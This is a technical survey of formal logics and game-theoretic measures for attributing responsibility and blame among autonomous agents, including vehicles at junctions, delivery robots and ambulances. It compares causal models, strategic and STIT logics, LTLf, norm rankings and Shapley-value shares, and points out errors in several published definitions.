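Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which gives a graded test instead of an all-or-nothing check of knowledge. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations someone considers possible, weighted by their probability. Suppose red assigns a 30% probability to blue going forward. If red goes forward and blue does too, red's move has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the crash. If blue stops, there is no crash, so the degree is 0. Red's degree of blame for going forward is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

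It is less clear whose probabilities count. The 2019 paper describes them as the acting agent's, while Dastani and Yazdanpanah attribute them to whoever is assigning the blame. The formula works either way, but the results can differ a lot. An investigator who knows that four in five drivers at this junction jump the lights would put red's blame at 0.8. The specification has to state whose probabilities the tool uses, and from what moment.

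Causal models capture little about agents. A modeller can let each vehicle control certain variables, but the equations do not represent why a vehicle chose as it did, what it could see or which rules applied. If the red vehicle's brakes had failed, its moving forward would still be a cause of the crash, even though its software had no alternative.

### Strategic logics

Strategic logics start from what agents can do. The model in the 2019 paper is a concurrent epistemic game structure. It lists the agents, the states, the actions available to each agent in each state, and the state that follows from each combination of actions. For each agent a, a relation ∼a links the states that a cannot tell apart. A strategy picks an action for every state. Only uniform strategies count, meaning those that pick the same action in states the agent cannot tell apart.

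The formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩□¬φ means that the group Γ has a strategy that keeps φ from ever being true, whatever everyone else does. Given a history h that ends in state q, Γ is backward responsible for φ if:

- φ is true in q;
- ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩□¬φ was true in some state q′ on h; and
- no smaller group within Γ had that power in q′.

In the crash, h runs from q0 to q1. Red could have stopped in q0 and in every state it cannot distinguish from q0, so ⟨⟨red⟩⟩□¬crash was true in q0 and red is backward responsible. Blue is also backward responsible. The two together could have prevented the crash as well, but they do not count as a responsible group because each could have prevented it alone.

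Yazdanpanah and colleagues call a group forward responsible for a state of affairs if it is a minimal group that can keep it from ever arising. They prove that a group is backward responsible exactly when it was forward responsible somewhere along the history, so designers and investigators can use the same checker. Checking who can bring about a good outcome, such as getting both vehicles across, needs a different formula, ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩(true U crossed), where "U" means "until".

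An earlier account by Bulling and Dastani (2013) has the same ability and minimality conditions but assumes perfect information and considers only a single joint move. It would be enough for the crash, where one stop determines the outcome, but not for a lorry that has to brake over several steps.

Because of the words "some state on h", whoever prepares the case can change who the tool lists as responsible by choosing where the history starts. If the log begins with red's owner taking it out of the garage, the tool will list the owner, who could have prevented the crash by leaving it there. Starting the history when the vehicles could first detect each other avoids this. The specification should therefore fix the starting point.

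To separate ability from knowledge, the tool can run the check twice. Without the ∼ relations, it finds which agents could have prevented the outcome. With them, it finds which agents could have done so by acting only on what they could see. The second check still counts too many agents. Suppose a vehicle reaches a fork in fog and cannot tell which of the two branches is icy. It goes left, hits the ice and crashes. "Always go right" is a uniform strategy that would have avoided the crash from the vehicle's actual state. The 2019 definition requires the strategy to work only from that state, so it holds the vehicle responsible even though the vehicle could only guess which branch was safe. For a single agent, the designer can fix this by requiring the strategy to work from every state the agent could not rule out. For a group, the designer also has to decide whose uncertainty counts. Dastani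 and Yazdanpanah describe another approach, by Naumov and Tao (2020), which checks directly whether agents knew about their strategies.

Informal readings of the definition can go wrong in the opposite direction. In one of Dastani and Yazdanpanah's scenarios, a building hides Alice from blue, and red can see her but doesn't tell blue. They conclude that blue had no strategy for avoiding her. But blue could have stopped whether or not Alice was there, so by the 2019 definition it did have a strategy, though no reason to use it. They add, more plausibly, that blue might have asked red or a roadside camera first. If the model includes asking as an action, the tool can check whether blue could have found out she was there.

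### Logics of seeing to it that

STIT is short for "seeing to it that". In these logics, several courses of events are open at each moment, and an agent's choice rules some of them out. The formula [α]φ is true if φ holds in every course of events that agent α's choice leaves open. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, add operators for what α knows (Kα), believes (Bα) and intends (Iα), and define six modes of responsibility:

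| | Contribution | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [α]φ | φ ∧ ¬[α]¬φ |
| Informational | Kα[α]φ | φ ∧ Kα¬[α]¬φ |
| Motivational | Iα[α]φ | φ ∧ Iα¬[α]¬φ |

Red did not see to it that there was a crash, because blue might have stopped. Neither the causal nor the informational contribution therefore applies. But the crash happened, and red knew that going forward would not rule it out, so red is responsible for a knowing omission. This is a useful category that falls between foreseeing the crash and merely having had a safe option.

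The formula for causal omission needs a correction before anyone programs it. An agent can see to it that φ is false only where φ is false, so ¬[α]¬φ is true whenever φ is true. The formula therefore makes every agent responsible for everything that happens, even events it could not have prevented. Adding ◇[α]¬φ, which means that α had a choice that would have ruled φ out, restores the intended meaning. With ◇Kα[α]¬φ, the language can also express that α had a choice it would have known ruled φ out, provided the model links the same action across situations that α cannot tell apart. A tool could then report foresight, knowing omission and know-how separately.

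The logic also has three kinds of "ought". What α objectively ought to do depends on the facts, what it subjectively ought to do depends on which situations it can tell apart, and what it doxastically ought to do depends on the expected value of its actions given its beliefs. If a faulty sensor convinces a vehicle that the road is clear, it may objectively ought to stop and doxastically ought to go. An investigator can use this difference to distinguish a wrong action from a wrong belief.

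Ramírez Abarca and Broersen grade blame from lowest to highest by whether the agent knew and intended what it was doing. Their formula for "low" blame requires both ¬φ and [α]φ, which cannot be true together, so a negation sign is presumably missing. A program that copied the formula would never assign that grade. Their grammar also covers only individual agents, so it cannot express that an operator and a shop worker could together have moved a robot.

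### Temporal logic on finite traces

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) takes the first-person view of one agent and treats everyone else as part of the environment. It uses linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), which describes runs that end, with operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually". A specification E lists what the agent may assume about the environment. An agent strategy σ and an environment strategy τ together produce a single run, Play(σ, τ).

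- The agent is passively responsible for ω if ω is true in Play(σ, τ) but false in Play(σ′, τ) for some other strategy σ′ it could have chosen.
- It is inexcusably passively responsible if, in addition, σ′ dominates σ, meaning that σ′ avoids ω against every environment strategy against which σ avoids it.
- It is actively responsible if σ leads to ω against every environment strategy that E allows, and ω was not inevitable.

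Suppose ω is "there is a crash" and blue was going to go forward regardless. Red is passively responsible, because it could have stopped. It has no excuse, because never moving avoids a crash whatever the environment does, and so dominates going forward. Red is not actively responsible, because blue might have stopped.

Now let ω be "red fails to get across safely". Never moving no longer helps. Waiting is better than going at once if blue goes first, but worse if blue would have let red through now and blocked it later. Neither strategy dominates the other, so red has an excuse for the crash, although it is still passively responsible. If E includes the assumption that blue will cross within five steps when red waits, red can be certain of getting across by waiting for blue, and it no longer has an excuse. This approach avoids a problem with a strict test of know-how, under which anyone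 who had a safe option is to blame, even if that option was useless. It also means that whoever writes ω and E has a lot of influence over who is excused.

The framework distinguishes anticipation, which concerns the responsibility a strategy might incur, from attribution after the event. Attribution is harder because a log records what blue did but not what it would have done if red had acted differently. De Giacomo and colleagues use a credulous standard, which finds the agent responsible if at least one environment strategy that fits the log would make it responsible. The 2019 paper suggests that a cautious judge who is unsure which history took place would require the finding to hold in every history that fits the evidence. A court would probably want the cautious standard here too. De Giacomo and colleagues' definitions also take the agent's whole strategy as an input, which an investigator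 might get from a manufacturer but not from a human driver.

### Assigned tasks and delegation

A strategic logic can check whether green could deliver its goods on time, but someone still has to record that the delivery was green's job. In 2022, Yazdanpanah and colleagues proposed assigning tasks only to agents that can do them and are accountable for doing them, and pointed to models of organisations for what the logic does not cover.

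Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio, in *The AThOS Project*, describe ADOPT, an accountability protocol that creates such a record as work goes on. An agent joins an organisation by taking a role, learns which powers come with it, and commits to using them when asked. Before accepting a goal, the agent can state what it needs. If the organisation agrees, it commits to providing what the agent needs, and the agent commits to the goal.

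They give the example of a wall-preparer on a building site who uses dark filler, so the painter cannot finish the wall at the agreed price. Under ADOPT, the painter would have asked for a white wall in advance, and the organisation would have added this to the preparer's goal. The preparer would then be accountable for the unfinished paintwork as well.

Each commitment has the form C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). Green's might be C(green, dispatcher, loaded by 9:00, delivered by 10:00). If the shop loads green late, the commitment expires and green is not accountable. If the shop loads green on time but green delivers late, green has violated the commitment. Delegation fits the same form. If green passes the job to blue, blue becomes accountable to green through a new commitment, and green stays accountable to the dispatcher under the original one.

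ADOPT's treatment of impossible goals would need attention before a responsibility tool used it. Under ADOPT, an agent that accepts an impossible goal is accountable for failing, because accepting the goal counts as declaring it possible. The 2021 analysis of the four forms makes accountability depend on ability, so it would not hold the agent accountable. ADOPT's rule seems fair for a contractor who priced the job. It is much less fair when the same company wrote both the dispatcher's software and the software that accepts jobs on green's behalf, because the company is then agreeing to its own request.

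The protocol also covers accountability only within the organisation. A pedestrian who trips over a robot has no role in the company, so nobody has a commitment to her. The company would have to enter its duties to outsiders as norms.

### Norms that conflict

A norm specifies states to avoid, so a tool can test whether an agent could have obeyed it by checking whether ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□¬violation holds. When there are several norms, they can conflict. For example, an autonomous ambulance might have to take a patient 6 kilometres to hospital within 5 minutes, where the speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour. The journey takes 7.2 minutes at the limit, and arriving on time requires averaging 72 kilometres an hour, so the ambulance cannot meet both requirements.

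The ambulance could have obeyed the speed limit or arrived on time, but not both. A tool that checks each norm separately will find the ambulance sanctionable whatever it does, either for speeding or for arriving late. A joint check, ⟨⟨ambulance⟩⟩(legal speed U hospital within 5 minutes), is false and exposes the conflict. Restricting the test to permitted actions does not resolve the conflict. It would excuse the late arrival, because no permitted action gets the patient there in time, but the hospital may well think the ambulance should have hurried.

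If the norms are ranked, the tool can check, for each violation, whether the agent could have obeyed the broken norm together with every norm ranked above it. Suppose prompt arrival outranks the speed limit. The ambulance could not have kept to the limit and still arrived promptly, so it is not sanctionable for speeding, though it would be for dawdling. A norm against endangering pedestrians should rank above both.

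The ranking is still crude, because it gives the same excuse to an ambulance that travels at 110 when 72 would be fast enough. The analyst can fix this by adding a norm against going faster than the emergency requires. A legal exemption for emergency vehicles differs from a ranking because it means there is no violation, rather than a violation without a penalty. The analyst should state in the finding which applies.

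It also matters whose ranking the tool uses. Dastani and Yazdanpanah ask whether a car that hits a pedestrian should be excused because its manufacturer designed it to put its passengers first, and it therefore never treated hitting a roadblock as an option. If the tool discards every alternative that the car disfavours, a manufacturer can avoid responsibility through how it programmes the car. The ranking should come from the law or the affected parties, and the tool should use the car's own preferences only as evidence about why it acted.

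### How far researchers have formalised intention

The STIT logic treats intention most directly. Its model gives each agent a collection of sets of possible courses of events, and the agent intends φ if φ is true throughout one of those sets. Any two intentions must be compatible, although most people have some that conflict. The main difficulty is that the modeller has to supply the intentions, because the logic can only be used to derive what follows from them.

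*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) defines intention using causal models, probabilities, and a utility function, which scores how much the agent values each outcome. An engineer can read a utility function directly from some planning software. For a controller trained by trial and error, the training reward may not describe the objective the controller learned.

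Cano Córdoba's thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) works from behaviour, modelling the setting as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. It introduces measures called agency and the intention quotient, and uses them to analyse unintended harm retrospectively.

A simple measure of intention would compare what the agent did with the best and worst it could have done. Suppose a car could have made the probability of a collision anywhere from 10% to 60%, and its driving made it 55%. It drove almost as if it was trying to collide. But a badly tuned car might drive the same way, so the measure gives evidence of intention, not proof. For most accidents, a tool can probably leave intention out. Where an offence requires intention, a person should judge whether it was present.

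### What the complexity results mean in practice

Complexity results describe how the work grows in the worst case as the input gets larger. For the strategic account, Yazdanpanah and colleagues prove that checking whether a given group is responsible is Δ₂ᴾ-complete. Roughly, a program can do this in a reasonable number of steps if it can call a solver for hard yes-or-no problems. Their procedure calls a model checker at most 1 + k(1 + |Γ|) times for a history of k steps, so 200 steps and a group of three take at most 801 calls. That is manageable if the model is small. But the work is measured relative to the model's size, and five vehicles with 100 possible positions each already give ten billion combinations.

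In LTLf, computation time depends mainly on the length of the formulas. Finding a strategy that avoids inexcusable passive responsibility amounts to finding a best-effort strategy, one that no other strategy strictly dominates. Such a strategy always exists, but finding one is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a formula of size n. That is 256 for n = 3 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6. Every algorithm for this problem shows this kind of growth on some inputs, and on those inputs a faster computer barely increases the size of formula that can be handled.

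The result concerns the worst case, and particular formulas may be much easier. Checking an existing strategy can also be hard as the formulas grow, but the computation needed grows only polynomially with the size of the strategy and the length of the log. A long log is therefore much less of a problem than a long rule book. An engineer can search for strategies at design time, with a few carefully chosen rules, and use the finished tool only for checking. The tool needs a time limit and should report that it has no answer when it reaches that limit.

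Checking the modified AC2 condition in a structural causal model may require trying every combination of other variables to hold fixed. With 20 other variables, a simple search would try about a million combinations for each new value of the suspected cause. Most accident models are probably smaller.

### Matching frameworks to requirements

The table compares the four families as the works above define them. "By hand" means the modeller can add the feature, but the framework gives it no special treatment.

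| Requirement | Causal models | Strategic logics | STIT logics | LTLf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective use | Needs a model of more than one event | Yes | Yes, for choices open at a moment | Yes, as anticipation |
| Knowledge | As probabilities, in the degree of blame | Yes, but test every state the agent cannot rule out | Yes, with belief as well | Partly: the agent sees past moves but not the environment's strategy |
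| Tasks | By hand | As goals, with a separate record of who has them | By hand | As goals of the one agent |
| Norms | By hand | As states to avoid, with a ranking | Yes, three kinds of "ought" | As formulas |
| Probability | Yes, over situations | No | Yes, in beliefs | No |
| Intention | With a utility function added | No | Yes, if the modeller supplies it | No |
| Cost | Grows with the combinations of variables | Δ₂ᴾ-complete in the size of the model | No result in the paper above | Up to 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the formulas |

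The "No" for probability under strategic logics matters in practice because the strategic definition requires a strategy to work against everything that might happen, however unlikely. If the model allows a tyre to burst at any moment, nobody can guarantee a safe journey, so the tool will find nobody responsible for a crash in which every tyre held. The modeller has to either leave very unlikely events out of the model and report the omission, or choose another framework. LTLf can still find passive responsibility for that crash, because its definition requires only that another strategy would have avoided the crash against the same environment strategy, in this case one in which no tyre bursts.

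In the pavement delivery robot case, the company, the injured pedestrian and the investigator need answers about groups, knowledge and who can prevent a repeat. A strategic logic with imperfect information covers most of this. The company would add a record of commitments for the operators' tasks and a ranked list of norms, and would use a small causal model when either of two parties' actions could explain the same injury. A single vehicle that only has to plan its own conduct could use LTLf.

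### A causal model used to assign future duties

A common mistake would be to use the causal model from an accident report to decide who should do what from then on. Suppose the company models the evening when a pedestrian fell over a stationary robot. The robot was blocking the pavement (S = 1), the operator did not move it (M = 0), and the fall follows the equation F = S ∧ ¬M. The intervention [M ← 1] gives F = 0, so the operator's omission was a cause. The company then writes a rule that the operator on duty must move any blocked robot within two minutes.

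A month later a robot loses its radio link and blocks another pavement. The operator cannot move it, and the new rule does not help. The causal analysis was right about the first evening, but an intervention sets M directly, whether or not anyone had an action that would set it. The context also fixed the circumstances of that evening, when the link was working, so the model had no variable for the link.

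A strategic model would include states in which the link is up or down and the operator is free or busy. In each state, the company would use ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩(true U moved) to find the smallest groups Γ that can get the robot moved. When the link is up and the operator is free, the operator can do it alone. When the operator is busy with another robot, a second operator is needed. When the link is down, only a repair engineer with a release key can do it, and if no engineer is on shift, nobody can. The company would learn that it has to change the rota before it writes the rule.

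Causal reasoning can still help at the design stage. Baier and colleagues describe methods that change parts of a system model and check whether the system still meets its specification. These methods work on a model of the whole system, but the company's model covered only one evening.

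## Dividing responsibility among the members of a group

A traveller sets out across a desert with one canteen of water. One enemy secretly poisons the water. A second enemy, unaware of the poison, empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. The traveller never drank the poison, and the second enemy removed only water that would have been fatal to drink. Yet the traveller would have lived if both enemies had left the canteen alone. Philosophers of law have argued for decades about who caused the death. Some say the second enemy did, and others say neither did.

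Under the strategic definition, neither enemy is individually responsible for the traveller's death. The poisoner could not have guaranteed the traveller's survival, because the second enemy could still empty the canteen, and when the second enemy acted, the water was already deadly. Only the two together could have kept the traveller alive, so they are responsible as a group.

The finding changes if the outcome is "the traveller dies of thirst" instead of "the traveller dies". The second enemy is then individually responsible, because leaving the poisoned water where it was would have prevented a death from thirst. But nobody should narrow the outcome just to get a single culprit, since the traveller's family cares that he died, whatever the cause.

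The accident in which green hits Alice just before blue would have hit her has the same structure, so only the pair is responsible under the strategic definition. That doesn't help a judge who has to treat green and blue separately.

### Voids and gaps

A responsibility void occurs when a group is responsible but each member's share is unclear. A responsibility gap occurs when no individual meets the chosen definition of responsibility. The canteen case is both. If two vehicles slide into each other on ice and nothing anyone did could have ruled out the collision, there is a gap but no void, because no group is responsible either.

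A void can also occur without a gap. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann (2024), in *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, describe three controllers who set the switches on the tracks into a station where one platform is closed. The first controller can keep a train away from the closed platform without help, while the other two can do so only together. If the train ends up there, there is no gap because the first controller is individually responsible, but there is a void because the other two are responsible as a pair with unclear shares.

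Researchers do not use "gap" and "void" consistently. Yazdanpanah and colleagues used "gap" in 2019 and 2022 for a case where the group is responsible but the individuals' shares are unclear. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, use both words for the lack of a responsible agent. Buyers need to know which meaning a tool's reports use, because the remedies differ. Unclear shares call for a rule that divides responsibility, while the lack of a responsible agent calls for another definition of responsibility or a change in how the agents make decisions.

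### Higher-order responsibility

Jiang and Naumov explain one such definition with factories on a river. It takes 15 kilograms of a pollutant to kill the fish, and factories A and B hold 20 kilograms each. A decides first whether to dump its pollutant, and B decides after seeing what A did. If A dumps, the fish die and nobody is individually responsible. B could no longer save them, and A could not have guaranteed their survival because B might have dumped even if A had not.

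But A could have held back. B alone would then have decided what happened to the fish, and would have been responsible if they died. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A second-order responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. In general, an agent is second-order responsible if the rule was broken with no agent responsible, and the agent had an action that would have prevented that outcome whatever the later agents did.

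The same step can be repeated. Suppose three factories hold 20 kilograms each, and A decides first, then B, then C. If A dumps, nobody is first-order or second-order responsible, but A is third-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once in a fixed sequence and break a rule that they could have kept, at least one of them is responsible at some order up to n.

Higher-order responsibility fits organisations well. If the delivery robot loses its radio link when no repair engineer is on shift, nobody on duty can move it. The manager who set the rota could not have guaranteed that it would move, since an engineer might have ignored the call. But the manager could have put an engineer on shift, and somebody would then have been responsible if the robot had stayed stuck. The manager is therefore second-order responsible.

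It works less well as a measure of blame. In the accident with Alice, it assigns the blame to green, provided blue could still have stopped after seeing green stop. That seems right. In the canteen case, it assigns the blame to the poisoner, whose poison nobody drank, and none to the enemy who emptied the canteen. The result depends on who chose first, regardless of who did the harm.

Jiang and Naumov see an advantage in second-order responsibility over group findings, which can lead to a "circle of blame" in which each member blames the others. If A holds back and then B and C both dump pollutant into a river, the responsible group is B and C, but only B is second-order responsible. Although this identifies one member, C might still have to explain why it dumped 20 kilograms of pollutant, even if the fish were already certain to die.

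### Changing the order of decisions

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when several agents are individually responsible for the same outcome. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses the example of a salsa competition to show how the order of decisions affects both responsibility gaps and diffusion. Ann, Bob and Charles each own a red, a white and a blue costume, and the judges disqualify the team unless Ann and one of the men wear the same colour.

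- If all three choose at once, none of them can guarantee a match. A disqualification leaves a gap.
- If they choose in the order Ann, Bob, Charles, each man can match Ann. There is no gap, but both men are responsible, so there is diffusion.
- If they choose in the order Bob, Charles, Ann, only Ann can guarantee a match. She alone is responsible, and there is neither a gap nor diffusion.

A designer could use this to decide, for example, whether a robot or its operator should commit to a move first. Changing the order does not always help. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, neither party alone could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, and reversing the order leaves the same problem.

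Jiang and Naumov point out that making agents choose in order cannot remove diffusion of responsibility that exists when they choose simultaneously. This casts doubt on the remark in *Higher-Order Responsibility* that give-way signs and similar rules make a specific driver responsible for an accident. At the two-vehicle intersection, a sign that gives the red vehicle priority leaves both vehicles responsible, because the red vehicle could still have stopped. Only a test for sanctionability would single out the blue one.

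Starting the history too late can also hide a responsible party. In another example, a driver brakes at a yellow light and a lorry hits his car from behind. The lorry could not have stopped, so only the driver who braked is responsible. If the history began a minute earlier, the lorry driver could have left a longer gap and would be responsible too.

Checking a large decision procedure for gaps is hard because, for every combination of actions that breaks the rule, the tool has to find an agent with an alternative that would have kept the rule whatever later agents did. This condition has three nested quantifiers ("for every", "there is", "whatever"), and the problem is Π₃-complete, where the subscript counts the levels of nesting. Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete, and so, surprisingly, is checking that a procedure has neither gaps nor diffusion. Checking whether responsibility up to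 order d closes every gap is Π_{2d+1}-complete, so each further order adds two levels.

These results apply when a formula describes the rule. If the designer instead writes out a tree of every possible sequence of choices, checking for gaps takes time polynomial in the size of the tree. But 20 agents with two actions each produce a tree with 1,048,576 endings.

### Two rules for degrees of responsibility

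Chockler and Halpern's rule for degrees of responsibility, which they define within a causal model, asks how far an agent was from being decisive. Let k be the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on what the agent did. The agent's degree is

1 / (k + 1)

and it is 0 if no set of changes would make the outcome depend on the agent. When red and blue both go forward and crash, the crash already depends on each of them. So k = 0 and both have degree 1.

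The Shapley value divides a total among the members of a group. For n agents, let v(J) be the value that a group J achieves, for example 1 if J could have prevented the outcome and 0 if it could not. Agent i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J) ]

where the sum runs over every group J that does not contain i. This amounts to letting the agents join one at a time, recording how much each adds on arrival, and averaging over all possible orders. In the crash, if red joins first, it can already prevent the crash and blue adds nothing. If blue joins first, red adds nothing. Each therefore gets 1/2.

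The results for four cases show how the rules differ. In the third case, three cameras vote on whether the road is clear, and all of them are wrong. The vehicle follows the majority, so two cameras would have had to vote differently to change its decision.

| Case | Chockler and Halpern | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue both go forward and crash | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Green or blue hits Alice, and the model does not record which | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
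| Three cameras wrongly report a clear road | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| The train reaches the closed platform | 1, 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 |

A Chockler–Halpern degree of 1 means that the agent could have changed the outcome alone, and 1/2 means that one other change was also necessary. The degrees need not add up to 1. A Shapley share is a portion of a fixed total, so it depends on how many others could have changed the outcome. If a traffic controller could also have prevented the crash, red's Chockler–Halpern degree would stay at 1, but its Shapley share would fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

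That fall is hard to justify if the number represents blame. Red did the same thing in both cases, and the presence of a negligent controller doesn't make red's conduct any better. Some philosophers reject the idea that responsibility is like a pie, where a bigger slice for one person leaves less for the others. They hold that how responsible someone is depends only on facts about that person. The pie analogy fits a repair bill better, because the shares of a bill have to add up to the total. A tool could reasonably report the Chockler–Halpern degree when the question is how close an agent was to preventing the harm, and the Shapley share when someone has to divide a cost.

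The Shapley value also gives the same result for the crash and for Alice's accident, although red alone could have prevented the crash and green alone could not have prevented the accident. This matters if degrees of responsibility are used to measure resilience, as Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2022) propose. They suggest that a system is more resilient when no agent has full responsibility for a task. If either of two agents can do a task, each has a Shapley share of 1/2 and the system survives the loss of one. If the task needs both agents, each share is still 1/2, but losing either agent stops the work. A designer should therefore look at which groups can do the task as well as at the degrees of responsibility.

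Yazdanpanah and colleagues argued for the Shapley value in 2019 on the grounds that equal shares ignore differences in power. In their example, a king dies after four community leaders drop pills into his wine. N and E first add 1 and 3 grams of a poison, then W and S add 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. Each gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, but 4 grams of either substance left over is deadly. The 8 grams of antidote cancel the poison, and the 4 grams of antidote left over kill the king. The smallest groups that could have prevented this are N and S, E and S, W and S, and N, E and W together. The Shapley value for these groups gives S a share of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. N and E get the same share although E's pill was three times as large, because a pill's size affects its owner's share only by changing what the owner could prevent.

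In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) object to rules of the 1/(k + 1) type because they depend only on the smallest group in which an agent makes the difference. An agent that is decisive in one group of three gets a higher degree of responsibility than an agent that is decisive in hundreds of groups of four. The Shapley value counts all the groups. This is an advantage if the model represents real opportunities, but a modeller who splits one opportunity into ten nearly identical ones will also raise the count.

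### The icy junction

In all these examples, chance plays no part in whether an action prevents the harm. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley value to cases where it does. Two autonomous vehicles, A1 and A2, approach a snowy junction, and they crash if neither stops. Braking fails to stop A1 with probability 0.2 and A2 with probability 0.6. Neither vehicle brakes, and they crash.

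Mu and Najib define v(J) as the lowest probability of a crash that everyone outside J could have achieved while the members of J did what they actually did. There are four values to work out:

- v(A1, A2) = 1, because a crash is certain if neither brakes.
- v(A1) = 0.6. A1 does not brake, so the crash happens whenever A2's brakes fail.
- v(A2) = 0.2, the probability that A1's brakes fail.
- v(nobody) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Both vehicles brake and both slide.

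With two agents, each share is the average of what the agent adds to the empty group and what it adds to the other agent:

A1: ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64

A2: ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88. Mu and Najib call this the attributable value, which is the difference between the probability of a crash given how the vehicles behaved and the lowest probability they could have achieved together. The remaining 0.12 is due to the ice. A1 has the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work, so not using them raised the probability of a crash more.

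These numbers describe the risk that the vehicles' strategies created. Suppose A2 had braked and slid, while A1 still did not brake. The probability of a crash would have been 0.6, and the same formula gives A1 a share of 0.48 and A2 a share of 0. If the crash happened, A1's share would still be 0.48, even though only A1 did anything wrong. A report that says "A1 is 48% responsible" would leave readers asking who has the other 52%. It would be clearer to say that A1 raised the probability of a crash from 12% to 60% by not braking.

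### Whether better brakes should raise a share

Now suppose that A2's brakes are perfect, and that neither vehicle brakes, as before. Then v(A1) = 0 and v(nobody) = 0, because A2 could have ruled out a crash. The other two values stay at 1 and 0.2. A1's share falls to ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.4, and A2's rises to ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 1 = 0.6. The vehicles behaved as before, but A2's share has risen from 0.24 to 0.6 because its brakes are better.

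If f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that the brakes of A1 and A2 fail, A1's share when neither vehicle brakes is ½ (1 − f₁)(1 + f₂). This share rises with the reliability of A1's brakes and falls with the reliability of A2's. If A1's brakes are certain to fail, its share is 0. That agrees with the avoidance-potential condition, under which Dastani and Yazdanpanah excuse a vehicle that has broken brakes and no other way to avoid the outcome.

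Mu and Najib think it reasonable to give more responsibility to a vehicle that could have guaranteed stopping. This view has some merit, since a strong swimmer who watches a child drown is more responsible than someone who can barely swim. But the rule seems to reward bad maintenance. An owner who lets the brakes wear out pays for a smaller share of the damage, and a manufacturer that improves its brakes pays for a larger one.

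Part of this worry disappears when the vehicle brakes. If both vehicles brake and slide into each other anyway, all four values are 0.12 and both shares are 0. An owner who buys good brakes therefore gets the larger share only if the vehicle does not use them.

The worn brakes are a harder problem, which again arises from where the history starts. Suppose A2's owner could have fitted winter tyres that morning, which would have made its braking perfect, but did not. If the model includes that choice as one of A2's actions, A2 could have ruled out the crash by fitting the tyres and braking. All four values are then the same as with perfect brakes. A2's share is 0.6 with or without the tyres, so the owner gains nothing by neglecting them. However, the share now covers both the owner and the vehicle's software, so the tool would have to divide it again between them.

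The incentive matters most when machines act on these numbers. Mu and Najib consider agents that weigh their reward against their degree of responsibility, and show how to compute a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) finds that the Shapley value is not "performance-incentivizing", so an agent that performs better may not receive a smaller share of the blame. The paper proposes a method that avoids this problem but deliberately assigns too little blame in total. A company that trains vehicles to keep their shares of blame low should check that they do so by driving more safely.

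### What the fairness axioms leave undecided

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it satisfies a set of conditions, or axioms, that a fair division should meet. Mu and Najib prove three of them for their measure:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to exactly the attributable value.
- Symmetry: two agents that contribute equally to every group get equal shares.
- Null player: an agent that makes no difference to any group gets nothing.

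These exclude some alternatives, such as the Banzhaf index, which averages an agent's contribution over all groups with equal weight. Each of the three cameras is decisive in two of the four groups that the other two can form, so each gets 1/2. The shares total 1.5, although there was only one wrong decision to divide. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* also notes that the index may over-blame agents.

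Mu and Najib also claim two properties that concern different outcomes. One is monotonicity: if one outcome implies another that the agents could have avoided, an agent's share for the second is at least as large as its share for the first. This fails at the ordinary intersection, where a crash implies that blue entered the junction. When both vehicles go forward, red's share is 1/2 for the crash but 0 for "blue entered the junction", because red had no influence on whether blue entered. These shares are sensible, so the claim of monotonicity should be dropped.

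The other claim, that an agent's share for "one outcome or the other" is never more than the sum of its shares for each, is false. Suppose red blocks the road so that blue can only steer left into a wall or right into a barrier, and blue steers left. Each vehicle has a share of 1/2 for hitting the wall, since blue could have steered right. Neither has a share for hitting the barrier, because that did not happen. But red's share for "blue hits something" is 1, which is more than 1/2 plus 0, because blue could not avoid hitting something. The proof wrongly treats the minimum of a sum as no larger than the sum of the minimums, when it is no smaller. A tool should therefore calculate the share for each outcome directly and never add up or compare shares for related outcomes. Otherwise, someone could change red's share by describing the same accident differently.

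Efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition hold, but all three apply to a given function v. They do not determine which outcome to use, when the history starts, what the agents knew or who counts as an agent. In the certain crash between red and blue, each has a share of 1/2. Suppose the modeller splits blue into a camera module and a braking module. If either module could have stopped the vehicle alone, three agents could each have prevented the crash, and red's share falls to 1/3. If both modules were needed to stop it, the case has the same structure as the controllers at the station, and red's share rises to 2/3.

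The accident is the same in each model, and each division satisfies the axioms. Blue's manufacturer would care which model the investigator uses. One safeguard is to fix the list of parties, divide responsibility among them, and then divide each party's share among its components. This keeps red's share at 1/2 however many modules blue contains.

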